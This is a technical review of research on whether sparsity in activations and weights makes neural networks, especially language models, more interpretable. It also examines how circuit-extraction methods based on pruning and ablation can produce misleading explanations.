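The monosemantic neurons had negative biases. A bias of −0.5, for example, means that a neuron fires only when its weighted input exceeds 0.5, so weak signals from features that overlap with its own don't activate it. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started every bias near −1 and let it decay slowly until neurons began to fire. This produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate they tried. They were about as monosemantic as the best networks trained with an L1 penalty on activations, and had a slightly lower task loss.

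This is the clearest case of selection in this line of research. Solutions with readable and unreadable neurons fit equally well, and an L1 penalty is only one way to reach the readable ones. We therefore can't infer from monosemantic neurons that a network was trained with a sparsity penalty.

However, the losses were equal only for some tasks and network sizes. The more monosemantic networks did slightly worse with 256 to 512 neurons and slightly better with more than 512. On a second task involving absolute values, they had the lower loss. Even the most readable networks kept about 65 polysemantic neurons, close to the number of input dimensions. Together, these neurons adjusted the confidence of the network's output. When the features were so common that about 128 were active at once, almost no monosemantic neurons remained.

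### Language models with few active units

Researchers have since applied strict activation limits to language models. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, kept only 64 active channels in the output of every layer except the last two, and introduced the limit gradually over the first 20% of training. In their largest models, which had 2,048 channels, the limit raised perplexity from 9.33 to 11.63. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.)

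Channels in the sparse models responded to a narrower range of tokens than those in the dense model. The sparsity penalty partly guarantees this result, because a channel that is off for most tokens cannot spread its activation over many of them. The comparison also favours the sparse models because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the residual stream of an ordinary transformer has no preferred axes, so there is little reason to expect its individual channels to be interpretable.

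On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the largest sparse model answered 33% correctly, compared with 64% for its dense twin. Takahashi and colleagues describe the loss of ability as small, but this is a large drop. A dense model with half as many channels had almost the same perplexity as the sparse model and answered 56% correctly. Two models can therefore predict the next token about equally well and still differ widely in ability. Sparsity pressure seems to have mostly created the narrower channels rather than revealed them, and it considerably reduced the model's ability.

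In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the activity of MLP neurons, which have preferred axes. Their five-layer model of children's stories could activate at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer on any token. They had a language model describe a neuron from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to predict which of 20 new texts would activate it, a test on which guessing would score 0.5.

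| Model | Neurons per layer | Active limit | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow dense | 256 | None | 0.565 |
| Dense with the same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | None | 0.605 |
| Dense with the same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | None | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Width alone seems to have helped somewhat, as it did in the toy models of Jermyn and colleagues, but limiting the number of active neurons helped more. The limit therefore seems to have created most of the readability. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to match the dense model's loss.

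The automated score may be high because neurons that rarely fire are easy to describe, whatever the network has learned. Heap and colleagues found high scores for SAEs even on transformers with random weights, so a top-k network with random weights would be a useful baseline here too. Interventions provide better evidence. When Korznikov and colleagues forced a hunger-related neuron to a strongly negative value, the model became much less likely to continue a story about a hungry boy with "eat".

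They also compressed one of the sparse layers by training a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to copy its outputs. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons, often with unrelated meanings, and each sparse neuron was concentrated in about 20 dense ones. This is what the superposition hypothesis predicts, and it shows how a dense layer could hide readable features. But this dense layer was trained to imitate a sparse one, whereas an ordinary dense layer learns from text and may not be a compressed version of any such sparse layer.

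### Feature directions fixed in advance

The ParityTransformer offers better evidence on whether features have directions of their own. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*. It has a sparse bottleneck before every MLP layer. A formula fixes the bottleneck's feature directions before training, mostly by turning each feature's number into a nearly random pattern of plus and minus signs. The design relies on the hypothesis that any large set of nearly perpendicular directions will produce interpretable features if only a few features can be active at once.

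The resulting features detected known properties of text at least as well as SAE latents from comparable dense models, and were better for steering the model's output and for precise interventions. Because the directions came from arithmetic rather than the data, training must have created the match between features and directions by adapting the network to use them. The concepts themselves may still come from the data, since SAEs on dense models can detect many of the same properties.

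The meanings of the directions also look partly arbitrary. Mack and colleagues found that positive and negative activations along the same direction usually had unrelated meanings, so they counted each direction as two features. Similarly, in incidental polysemanticity, pairs of features can share a neuron with opposite signs. A direct test of the hypothesis would be to train the same model with several sets of directions, including a learned one.

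Mack and colleagues estimate that a ParityTransformer with 1.3 billion parameters, though more readable, takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as a dense model of similar ability. The increase is still far smaller than for Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models.

### Extreme sparsity and dead units

Some sparsity may make units easier to read, but Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) argue in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* that extreme sparsity causes "interpretability collapse". They attached sparse dictionaries to a small image autoencoder and trained the two together while reducing the number of active latents from 500 to 50. The images came from two artificial datasets, dSprites (which varies five properties) and Shapes3D (which varies six).

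By the end of training with a top-k rule, 34% of the latents were dead on dSprites and 63% on Shapes3D. With an L1 penalty instead, the figures were 42% and 91%. Another 100 rounds of training revived very few of the dead latents. Meanwhile, the quality of the reconstructed images stayed about the same.

These results don't show that sparsity makes features unreadable. The dead units were dictionary latents, not neurons of the image network, and an unused latent is not the same as one that is hard to interpret. Even with 34% dead, more than 5,000 of the 8,192 latents remained in use for images that vary in only five ways. The threshold for counting a latent as dead stayed at 0.1% of inputs while the average latent's activity fell from about 6% of inputs to 0.6%, so some increase in dead latents was likely whatever the latents represented.

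Roy and colleagues also counted specialised latents, those that carry a lot of information about one property of the image. Their dSprites count is unreliable because they report both 1,188 and 328 for the same final condition. On Shapes3D, the number of specialised latents fell from 905 to 328. The number of live latents fell almost as steeply, so the share of them that were specialised fell only slightly, from about 12% to 11%.

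Dead units are still a problem, but sparsity may not make them unavoidable. In the main version of the Sparse Transformer, which had 8 of 8,192 neurons active, only 3.5% of neurons were dead, though the figure rose to 23% when Korznikov and colleagues doubled the width. As many as 90% of features died in early ParityTransformer runs, until Mack and colleagues rescaled each feature's score using its running average and spread. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that their death rates changed when they improved their method of reviving latents.

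## Forcing most weights to zero during training

Weight sparsity limits the connections between neurons, which a limit on activations does not do. With only activations limited, a neuron that fires on one input in a thousand can still read from every channel of the residual stream, so knowing when it fires may not help anyone trace why it fires.

### Keeping one weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues trained transformers much like GPT-2 with an ordinary optimiser, but after every training step they kept only the entries of each weight matrix that were largest in absolute value and set the others to zero. They kept the same fraction of entries in every matrix, including the ones that turn tokens into vectors and back. This fraction started at 100% and fell steadily over the first half of training, until about 1 weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models.

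The optimiser still computes updates for weights at zero, so a missing connection can return. But a single step has to make its weight larger than the smallest surviving weight, or the rule sets it back to zero. Training therefore probably determines most of the connections while the limit on nonzero weights is still loose. Gao and colleagues suspect that their method explores the possible connection patterns inefficiently. They also keep at least four nonzero weights per neuron to reduce the number of dead neurons.

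The same models have a milder limit on activations. At each node, whether inside a layer or where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, they keep only the largest quarter of the activations and set the rest to zero. The residual stream itself has no such limit.

Other features of these models besides sparsity also favour tidy circuits. The attention heads are small, which seemed to make them more monosemantic. A separate dense table stores how often one token follows another, so the sparse weights don't have to. The models were trained on code that other language models wrote, and part of that code is deliberately simple and repetitive.

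### Circuits for twenty small tasks

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, including the quote-closing task, that each require the model to choose between two next tokens. In another, the model has to follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set and with "+=" if it is a string. Others test whether the model can tell if a list needs one closing bracket or two, or if a line began with "for" or "while".

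For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest set of nodes that could perform it when all other nodes were mean-ablated. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which means giving the correct token a probability of about 86%. They then counted the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes. The roughly sixteenfold difference is an average over these tasks, comparing a sparse and a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. It held at every target loss.

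They also studied three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose circuits that looked simple, so these three are probably tidier than most.

To close a string, the model uses two neurons in the first MLP layer that respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it indicates where the string begins. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, so it indicates the type.

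An attention head in a later layer then copies the type of the opening mark to the end of the string. The head compares each token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and copies values from the tokens whose keys match best. Here the first neuron supplies the key and the second supplies the value. The query at the last token is nearly constant, so the head finds the opening mark by its key and copies its value, whose sign determines the closing mark.

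Gao and colleagues tested whether the query is constant by fixing it at one value across all their training text. This raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, while switching the query off raised it by 0.000147, so treating the query as constant is a good but inexact approximation.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. One node in the circuit keeps its meaning outside the task. Across the training text, its value is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues picked this node because it was unusually clean, and they note that other nodes are less clean.

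The bracket-counting circuit determines whether the model outputs "]" or "]]". An opening bracket activates three residual channels, which one attention channel combines into a bracket detector. The attention head gives almost equal weight to every token so far, so its output is the detector's average over the context. A second head activates only when that average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

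An average is an odd way to count, and it predicts specific mistakes. If 2 of 20 tokens are opening brackets, the average is 0.10, and if only 1 is, the average is 0.05. But 2 brackets among 40 tokens also give 0.05, so a long nested list should look like a short flat one. The complete sparse model does fail on long nested lists, and unmatched brackets in an earlier comment can make it close a flat list twice. Since these failures occur in the unpruned model, they are better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's score on its own task. (The long-list failure also occurs in dense models of similar ability.)

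The drawing of this circuit, with seven nodes and four edges, is partly the result of editing. The circuit's channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues left out another 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, which have 1,217 more connections. They also removed some components that seemed redundant and rescaled others to compensate, and they acknowledge that rescaling can hide superposition. In one case, they tested a supposedly redundant signal by replacing it with a scaled copy of an earlier one. This raised the loss by 0.0007 per token, while removing the signal raised it by 0.004.

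The third circuit tracks a variable's type. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit or the bracket circuit without already knowing the task.

### What the dense twin shows

The two models predict code equally well, so the compactness of the sparse circuits comes from training. Training is closer to creating these compact circuits than to selecting them, because a sparse model needs far more computing power to reach the same loss.

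However, part of the sixteenfold difference may come simply from limiting the number of connections per neuron. In a dense model, ten neurons that read from ten channels have 100 edges between them. If each neuron can have only four connections, there are at most 40 edges, even if the circuit still needs all ten neurons and all ten channels. The edge count can therefore fall while the number of parts a person has to understand stays the same.

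A dense model may also have a more compact description than its own neurons provide. Suppose four neurons each read the same four channels with a weight of 1, which takes 16 connections. If we insert a unit that sums the four channels and passes the total to all four neurons, the same computation takes 8 connections.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to dense models that have already been trained. The method approximates a weight matrix W by the product AB of two mostly zero matrices, and treats the units between A and B as the nodes. The paper does this for single matrices in models with up to 27 billion parameters, and for every attention and MLP matrix in GPT-2. For single matrices, the resulting circuits needed fewer connections than those from other replacement methods to reach the same level of sufficiency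 or necessity. Dense factorisations that reproduced W exactly did not give the same advantage, so the sparsity of A and B mattered.

Some compactness is therefore possible without sparse training, if we can choose new units. But a matrix has many factorisations, so choosing a compact one looks like selection, and a unit with few connections isn't necessarily readable.

Circuit size doesn't show whether the sparse model's algorithm is also new. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models tend to make large errors on the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different seeds. A shared algorithm would explain this, but so would some parts of the code being harder to predict than others.

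### Capability, width and remaining mixtures

Gao and colleagues varied the number of nonzero weights, the total size of the model and the limit on activations, changing one at a time.

With total size fixed, setting more weights to zero made circuits smaller but raised the loss on ordinary code. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant made circuits smaller and lowered the loss. A wider model has more neurons, each with fewer connections, which reduces the need for features to share neurons. But Gao and colleagues have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. Training on more text also lowered the loss but generally made circuits larger.

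The limit on activations mattered less. Adding some activation sparsity to weight sparsity helped, but too much gave worse models for the same circuit size. Weight sparsity also makes activations sparser by itself. As Gao and colleagues removed weights, the values in the residual stream became more sharply peaked around zero, although no rule limits them directly. With sparse weights, a model could also have more active units before its features became polysemantic. Weight sparsity therefore seems to be the main cause of the small circuits, but the two effects overlap too much to measure separately.

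Some nodes remain polysemantic, especially in circuits for harder tasks. Concepts are often spread over several nodes that also serve other functions, though this happens less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to any network, or that their models are still too narrow even with thousands of channels. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted.

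By another measure, however, sparser weights seem to make circuits less readable. Gao and colleagues restricted every node in a circuit to two values, "on" and "off", and measured how much worse the circuit performed. The results were noisy, but among models of the same total size, circuits usually lost less performance when the model had more nonzero weights. This may be because a circuit with few nodes has to carry more information in the strength of each. In the bracket circuit, for example, the strength of one channel distinguishes a single list from a nested one. So removing weights may leave fewer nodes to explain but make each one harder to explain fully.

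### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do other things elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's single-weight test covers the full range of text a model was trained on.

After switching off an MLP weight, they show a language model the positions where the prediction changed most, with eight tokens of context on either side, and it writes 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. A rule might be "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To score a rule, they switch the weight back on only where the rule holds:

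recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L₀) / (L_off − L₀)

L₀ is the original loss, L_off is the loss with the weight off everywhere, and L_rule is the loss with the weight on only where the rule holds. The inverse uses the same formula, but with the weight on only where the rule fails. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse.

Suppose switching a weight off raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule holds cuts the rise to 0.0001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else cuts the rise only to 0.0009, the inverse is 0.1, so the score is 0.9. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and holds at no more than half of all positions. A random rule within that limit would score about 0.5 at best.

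The strictest test rescores the winning rule on ten fresh samples of text and requires a reliably high average.

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed on one fresh sample | Passed the strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model, about 99% zeros | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model, about 98% zeros | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense twin of the story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
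| Pythia-70m, a dense model of general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero. The code model comes from Gao and colleagues, and the two story models come from Drori's replication. Only the story models have the same architecture and training data, so the fairest comparison is between those two.

The figures depend heavily on the strictness of the test. An earlier version of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reported 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, matching the results on one fresh sample. Changing the language model that wrote the rules moved some rates by up to 30 percentage points. The ranking of the four models stayed the same throughout.

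Repeated sampling also shows why the dense models do so much worse on the strictest test. In the sparse models, 85–90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted from one sample of text to the next, compared with only 47% in Pythia-70m. Many of Pythia-70m's apparent successes were therefore due to chance.

The sparse story model appears to have fewer readable weights than its dense twin, even though a higher share of its weights are readable. For every 1,000 possible connections, the sparse model has about 20 nonzero weights, of which about 2 pass the strictest test. The dense twin has 1,000 nonzero weights, of which about 15 pass. These estimates are rough because they assume that the MLP layers are as sparse as the whole model, and because the twin's 1.5% pass rate has a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. But they suggest that sparse training raises the share mainly by removing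 unreadable weights. Each readable weight also tends to matter more in sparse models. In these models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal changes the loss by at least 0.0001 pass the test. Dense models have hardly any weights with that much effect.

Some of the readability may also come from the sparse connections themselves. Most of the rules test for particular tokens. In the sparse code model, the matrix that turns tokens into vectors is mostly zeros too, so an average channel receives direct input from only about 20 of the 2,048 tokens in the vocabulary. An early-layer weight applied to this channel will mostly matter when one of those tokens appears, whether or not the 20 have anything in common. Running the same test on a sparse network with randomly placed connections would be a useful null baseline.

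The rules can also miss weights that do have a simple description. For example, one weight stops the model from closing a quoted string too early. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim allowed only rules about the current token, the best one scored −0.98, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. Allowing rules about tokens up to eight positions back raised the best score to 0.83. These rules would still miss weights that depend on meaning or on text further back.

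The test can also find distinctions that aren't visible in a neuron's activations. In the code model, a neuron that seems to detect digits has nine nonzero input weights, and different ones matter for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. But a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes or how the nine weights combine.

### Pruned image models

Results for image models are less encouraging. In *Sparse but not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned DeiT-III, a trained vision transformer that classifies photographs into 1,000 categories. Zhang used Wanda, which multiplies the size of each weight by the typical strength of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products. After removing 70% of the weights, Zhang trained the model for two more passes through the data. Its accuracy fell from 83.7% to 80.4%.

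Zhang then extracted circuits for 100 categories, using a search based on Gao and colleagues' method. The dense model's circuits contained 32.4% of its connections on average. The pruned model's circuits contained 12.9% of the dense model's total, or about 2.5 times fewer connections.

This reduction is no larger than pruning alone would produce. The dense circuits used about a third of the available connections, and removing 70% of those at random would leave 9.7% of the total, which is less than the pruned model's circuits used. The pruned circuits used about 43% of the connections that survived. Zhang makes the milder claim that the lower count partly reflects having fewer connections to choose from.

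The pruned models' circuits also seemed to need more nodes than the dense model's, 41.6% compared with 29.0%. Zhang took this as a sign that pruning spreads the computation over more units. But the figure was already 36.4% after removing only 10% of the weights, so much of the increase may come from the extra training, which the dense model did not receive. When Zhang matched the circuits for fidelity, those of the 70%-pruned models contained less than one percentage point more nodes than the dense model's.

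Other measures of readability did not improve consistently:

- **Neurons.** Zhang measured how well the most important neurons distinguished one category from the others, how many categories they responded to, and how consistently they responded within a category. None of these changed systematically with pruning. In a further test, extra training without pruning had a much larger effect on how well neurons distinguished categories than pruning did.
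- **SAE latents.** The same measures showed no steady gain for latents fitted to the last layer. The pruned model was also harder to reconstruct, with the share of variance explained falling from 99.3% to 94.1%.
- **Attribution maps.** These highlight the pixels that are supposed to matter most for a prediction. Revealing those pixels first should quickly make the model confident, and by this test the maps improved slightly with light pruning but were worse at 70% than at 30%. Deleting those pixels first should quickly reduce confidence, and here the 70%-pruned model did better. But its confidence also fell faster when Zhang deleted pixels at random, so part of this gain is just fragility.

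Frankle and Bau (2019) had reached a similar result earlier with a different kind of image model. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, they asked whether pruning makes a network more interpretable by clearing away clutter, makes it less interpretable by forcing concepts to share units, or makes no difference. They pruned ResNet-50, an image classifier, 20% at a time. After each round, they reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training and trained the network again.

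Frankle and Bau measured interpretability with network dissection, which compares the image regions where a unit is strongly active with regions that people have labelled as, for example, a colour, a texture or an object. A unit counts as interpretable if the overlap is more than 5% of the combined area. The number of such units, out of 2,048, never rose as they removed weights. It stayed about the same until they had removed more than 80% of the weights, then fell along with accuracy.

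With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the interpretable units remained interpretable, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept. Most of this structure therefore existed without the sparsity pressure and remained under it. Restarting from the same early weights probably helped preserve it, since each unit had already begun to specialise. *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (2024) also reports no significant relationship between the amount of pruning and an automated interpretability score (correlation 0.09).

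### Why the results differ

The language and image studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found fewer connections per circuit, but they differ on whether the units become easier to interpret. The image studies measured this more systematically than Gao and colleagues did. Zhang's neuron measures are narrow, because they depend on the dataset's categories. A neuron that responds to fur would score poorly on them, as it would on Leavitt and Morcos's selectivity index.

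The models differ greatly in sparsity. Zhang's main model keeps 30% of its weights, so a neuron that once took input from 768 channels still takes input from about 230. The digit neuron in the code model takes input from nine. A person can check nine connections one by one, but 230 are hardly easier to follow than 768.

Even a few connections per neuron can produce tangled computation if signals pass through many layers. If every neuron connects to four others, a signal can reach up to 1,024 neurons in five steps. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (Sharma, Goodman and Akarca, 2026) describes a related problem in small recurrent networks, which pass their activity back to themselves at each step. The networks had organised pathways, but this was barely visible in the individual weights. Sharma and colleagues trained the networks to average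 several groups of inputs separately, with an L1 penalty on the recurrent weights. These weights had a correlation of 0.24 with the ideal pattern. The correlation rose to 0.99 when the researchers added up the influence of all paths from input to output.

Training method may matter too. Zhang pruned a finished model and had little time to reorganise it, which he names as a limitation. Gao and colleagues tightened the limit on nonzero weights during half of training, while the model was still learning what to compute. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Frankle and Bau retrained their networks almost from the start after each round of pruning, and the networks still didn't become more interpretable.

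Width may be more important. Pruning keeps the number of neurons the same and gives each one fewer connections, so any pressure on features to share neurons remains. Gao and colleagues could spread a fixed number of nonzero weights over a much wider network, and widening improved both loss and circuit size. If width is the main reason, a pruned image model should stay polysemantic however carefully researchers retrain it, while a much wider one with the same number of nonzero weights should not. Training the wider model from scratch and scoring it with Zhang's measures would test this.

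## Cutting a network down to a small circuit

Gao and colleagues found their circuits for closing quotes and counting brackets by running a second optimisation after training. That optimisation puts sparsity pressure on the explanation instead of the network, so a circuit can look simple for reasons that have little to do with how the model works.

### Learning which nodes to keep

Gao and colleagues give each node i an adjustable number τᵢ between −1 and 1. A node with a positive τᵢ stays on, and the search mean-ablates every other node, for all prompts and all tokens. The network's weights don't change. The search adjusts only the τᵢ, to minimise

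task loss + c × (number of nodes left on)

where c is the price of keeping one more node.

Like an L0 penalty, this objective has no useful slope to follow. Gao and colleagues therefore use the hard switch to compute the circuit's output, but the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve to compute the updates. They then adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches the target loss, and rescale its output scores because pruned networks are often badly calibrated. They say it is unclear whether this rescaling is principled. They tune the search by running it 256 times for each model-task pair.

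The resulting circuits are much smaller than those Gao and colleagues get when they rank nodes by estimated effect on the task loss. Bhaskar and colleagues use a similar method, but mask connections instead of nodes, and have applied it to models with billions of parameters.

Circuit size also depends on what replaces the activations of the discarded nodes. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in the ablation method. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, replace each discarded component with the constant that gives the lowest loss, and get smaller and more accurate circuits than earlier methods do. This may be a fairer way to measure a component's importance, but it also gives the search more freedom, because the constants can account for some of the circuit's measured performance.

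Gao and colleagues had early success with a third option, replacing activations with those from a paired prompt that has the opposite answer. This made good scores easier to get, but the circuits were unsatisfying. In the variable-type task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the method missed the part of the circuit that copies the name.

### When discarded parts cancel out

A small example shows how a circuit can give the right answers without working the way the full model does.

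Suppose a model chooses between "she" and "he" by adding the outputs of eight nodes. A positive total favours "she" and a negative total favours "he". Let g be 1 for a female name and −1 for a male one. Six nodes contribute 0.5g each, node A contributes 3g, and node B contributes −3g. A and B may be useful on other tasks, but they cancel on this one, so the other six nodes determine the answer.

If we treat the total as log-odds and set c at 0.05, the search sees these values:

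| Nodes left on | Total for a female name | Probability of "she" | Task loss plus size penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 3 | 95% | 0.45 |
| The six small nodes | 3 | 95% | 0.35 |
| A alone | 3 | 95% | 0.10 |
| A and B | 0 | 50% | 0.79 |
| All except A | 0 | 50% | 1.04 |

The search will keep only A. This one-node circuit matches the full model's output for every name, but it uses a route that the full model never uses, because B always cancels A there. With equal numbers of male and female names, every node's average is zero, so zero ablation and mean ablation give the same result.

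A also passes the necessity test. When it is switched off in the full model, B cancels the six small nodes and the model does no better than chance. A circuit can therefore be both sufficient and necessary, the two properties Gao and colleagues tested for, and still give the wrong explanation.

Gao and colleagues argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, because pushing a network into unfamiliar states should hurt performance much more often than it helps. That is plausible for a randomly chosen set of nodes. But the search selects for exceptions, and a network with 10,000 nodes has about 10⁸⁷ subsets of 30 nodes to choose from.

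They acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful under causal scrubbing, a stricter test. It requires, among other things, that a supposedly irrelevant node can take any value it has on ordinary text without affecting the result. In their early experiments, passing this test was much harder than getting good performance under mean ablation.

### Masks on random networks

Researchers working on image recognition had already found that choosing which weights to remove can be a powerful form of training. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) trained a network and noted which weights ended up large without changing sign. They then reset those weights to their random starting values and set the rest to zero. The resulting network classified 80% of handwritten digits correctly, where guessing would give 10%. When they replaced each remaining weight with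 a constant of the same sign, accuracy rose to 86% on the digits and reached 41% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

These masks contained information from a trained network. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) learned the mask directly by giving each random weight a score and keeping the highest-scoring ones. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, a masked random network matched a standard trained network that had more weights.

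There is a counting argument for why good subnetworks should exist. If each of S subnetworks has a tiny chance q of performing well, the chance that none does is roughly (1 − q)^S. With q at one in a billion and S at ten billion, this is about 0.005%, and S grows extremely quickly with a network's width. The formula gives only an intuition, because it treats overlapping subnetworks as independent.

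The result extends to language. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) reused a single layer of random weights with a different mask at each level. With word embeddings from a trained model, the masked network reached 98% of a small trained transformer's translation score on one dataset and 92% of a larger one's on another.

The comparison with circuit extraction is only partly valid. A mask over a million weights makes a million yes-or-no choices, whereas choosing 30 nodes out of 10,000 is equivalent to only about 290 such choices. But the circuit tasks are much easier than recognising photographs. Sorting ten names into two groups needs very little information, so even a node mask could have enough freedom to create a solution. Another difference is that circuit researchers prune trained models, which already contain useful parts,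 so some of what their search finds is probably real. Running the same search on an untrained weight-sparse model would show how much the mask can do by itself.

### Drori's tests

In February 2026, Drori published a set of tests for this kind of failure, using two-layer models trained on simple stories. In the main task, the model completes sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". The sentences use ten different names. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits than a dense one, though on a task about question marks only two of the three sparse models did.

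The search needed about 30 nodes for the nonsense task described earlier, in which "is" follows male names and "when" follows female ones. The real pronoun task needs only about 10 for a similar loss, so circuit size is some evidence of what the model learned. But a researcher who had only the 30-node circuit couldn't tell from its size that the task was nonsense, since some real tasks need circuits at least that large. Part of the circuit may also be computation the model normally uses. The model must already distinguish male names from female ones to choose pronouns, so the search may only have had to connect that distinction to "is" and "when".

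In the full model, one attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pronoun circuit keeps this head but none of the nodes that determine where it attends, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because its remaining nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so averaging over the sentence gives a weaker version of the same signal. Someone reading the circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to locate the name, and would miss an important part of what the model does.

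Some nodes play a different role in the circuit than in the full model. The change is fairly mild for the node described earlier, which responds negatively to female names in the circuit and positively to male names in the full model, because it seems to give male names the higher value in both. Two other nodes have roles in the circuit that disappear in the full model. In the circuit, one node's value at the end of the sentence depends on the gender of the first name, but in the full model its value there doesn't depend on that name. The other node separates questions from statements only in the circuit.

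Drori's third task used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The two names in the pruning data always had opposite genders, so a model could predict the pronoun equally well by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. These rules disagree when both names have the same gender. On those sentences, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, compared with 89% when the genders differed, so it must mainly follow the first rule rather than the second.

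Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starting masks and data orders, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those runs produced a circuit that almost always got same-gender sentences wrong, as the second rule would. The full model may give that rule a little weight, which would explain why it does better when the two rules agree. If so, pruning made a minor influence look like the whole explanation. Including same-gender sentences in the pruning data would prevent this mistake, but researchers can't anticipate every such ambiguity.

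Normalisation may be part of the cause. Transformers rescale the residual stream before producing an output, and pruning makes that stream smaller. Suppose ten nodes each add 0.3 towards the correct word and the whole vector has length 10. Rescaling the vector to length 1 reduces their total contribution from 3 to 0.3. If the circuit keeps only one of the ten nodes and the vector shrinks to length 1, the contribution after rescaling is still 0.3, so the circuit gives the same answer with a tenth of the evidence.

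To prevent this, Drori fixed the scaling at the full model's values. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. They handled same-gender sentences better in a model 3,072 channels wide but worse in one 1,024 channels wide, so normalisation can't be the only problem.

### How far the criticism reaches

Drori's models are smaller than Gao and colleagues', most of which have eight layers, and the pruning method differs. Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits. Drori later suggested that mean ablation might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. A commenter on the post who had run similar experiments was surprised, because mean ablation had generally given smaller circuits in those experiments. The 100 runs also shared one set of tuned settings, so an unlucky choice could have affected all of them.

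Drori presents the results as a criticism of the pruning algorithm only, which seems right, since the tests compare circuits with the sparse models they came from. But the claim that sparse models have much smaller circuits also depends on pruning, and Drori proposes rechecking it with a more faithful method. The criticism applies less to the evidence for the bracket-counting circuit, because that circuit correctly predicted mistakes in the unpruned model.

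A second commenter objected that searching through enough randomly shaped pieces of metal will eventually turn up a usable screw, but that this doesn't make a screw's shape uninformative about its purpose. The commenter also equated the random-network results with the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that large networks contain small subnetworks that can be trained to perform well. Drori replied that those subnetworks still need training, while the masked random networks work without any, and the commenter conceded the point. The screw analogy is still a fair warning against dismissing every extracted circuit. It also suggests that a researcher would need to check whether the full network uses a circuit for the purpose its structure suggests.

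Simple checks for this can fail too. Drori ranked nodes by how much the task loss rose without them and counted how many of the top 20 appeared in each circuit. All the circuits scored poorly, but many of the missing nodes seemed only to keep activations at normal levels, so Drori doubted the measure.

### Choosing ablations adversarially

A third commenter, who works on splitting a network's weights into simpler parts, had seen the same problem and suggested using a second optimisation to choose which nodes outside the circuit to switch off and which to leave on, so as to maximise the loss, instead of switching them all off. The circuit passes only if it still performs well under the worst combination.

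In the eight-node example, this test rejects A alone, because the adversary can leave B on and switch off the six small nodes. It also rejects the six small nodes alone, because the adversary can leave B on and switch off A. To guarantee the full model's exact output, we have to keep all eight nodes. The test rules out the false explanation, but it also makes us keep A and B, which cancel each other and have no overall effect on this task.

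Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied the idea to a language model with 67 million parameters. They divided its weight matrices into simple parts, about 10,000 of which the model uses. They then searched for the parts that make it continue "The princess lost" with "her", once with an ordinary mask and once against an adversary.

| | Parts kept | Probability of "her" with only those parts | Probability under adversarial ablation |
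|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | All | 0.586 | – |
| Ordinary search | 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| Adversarial search | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

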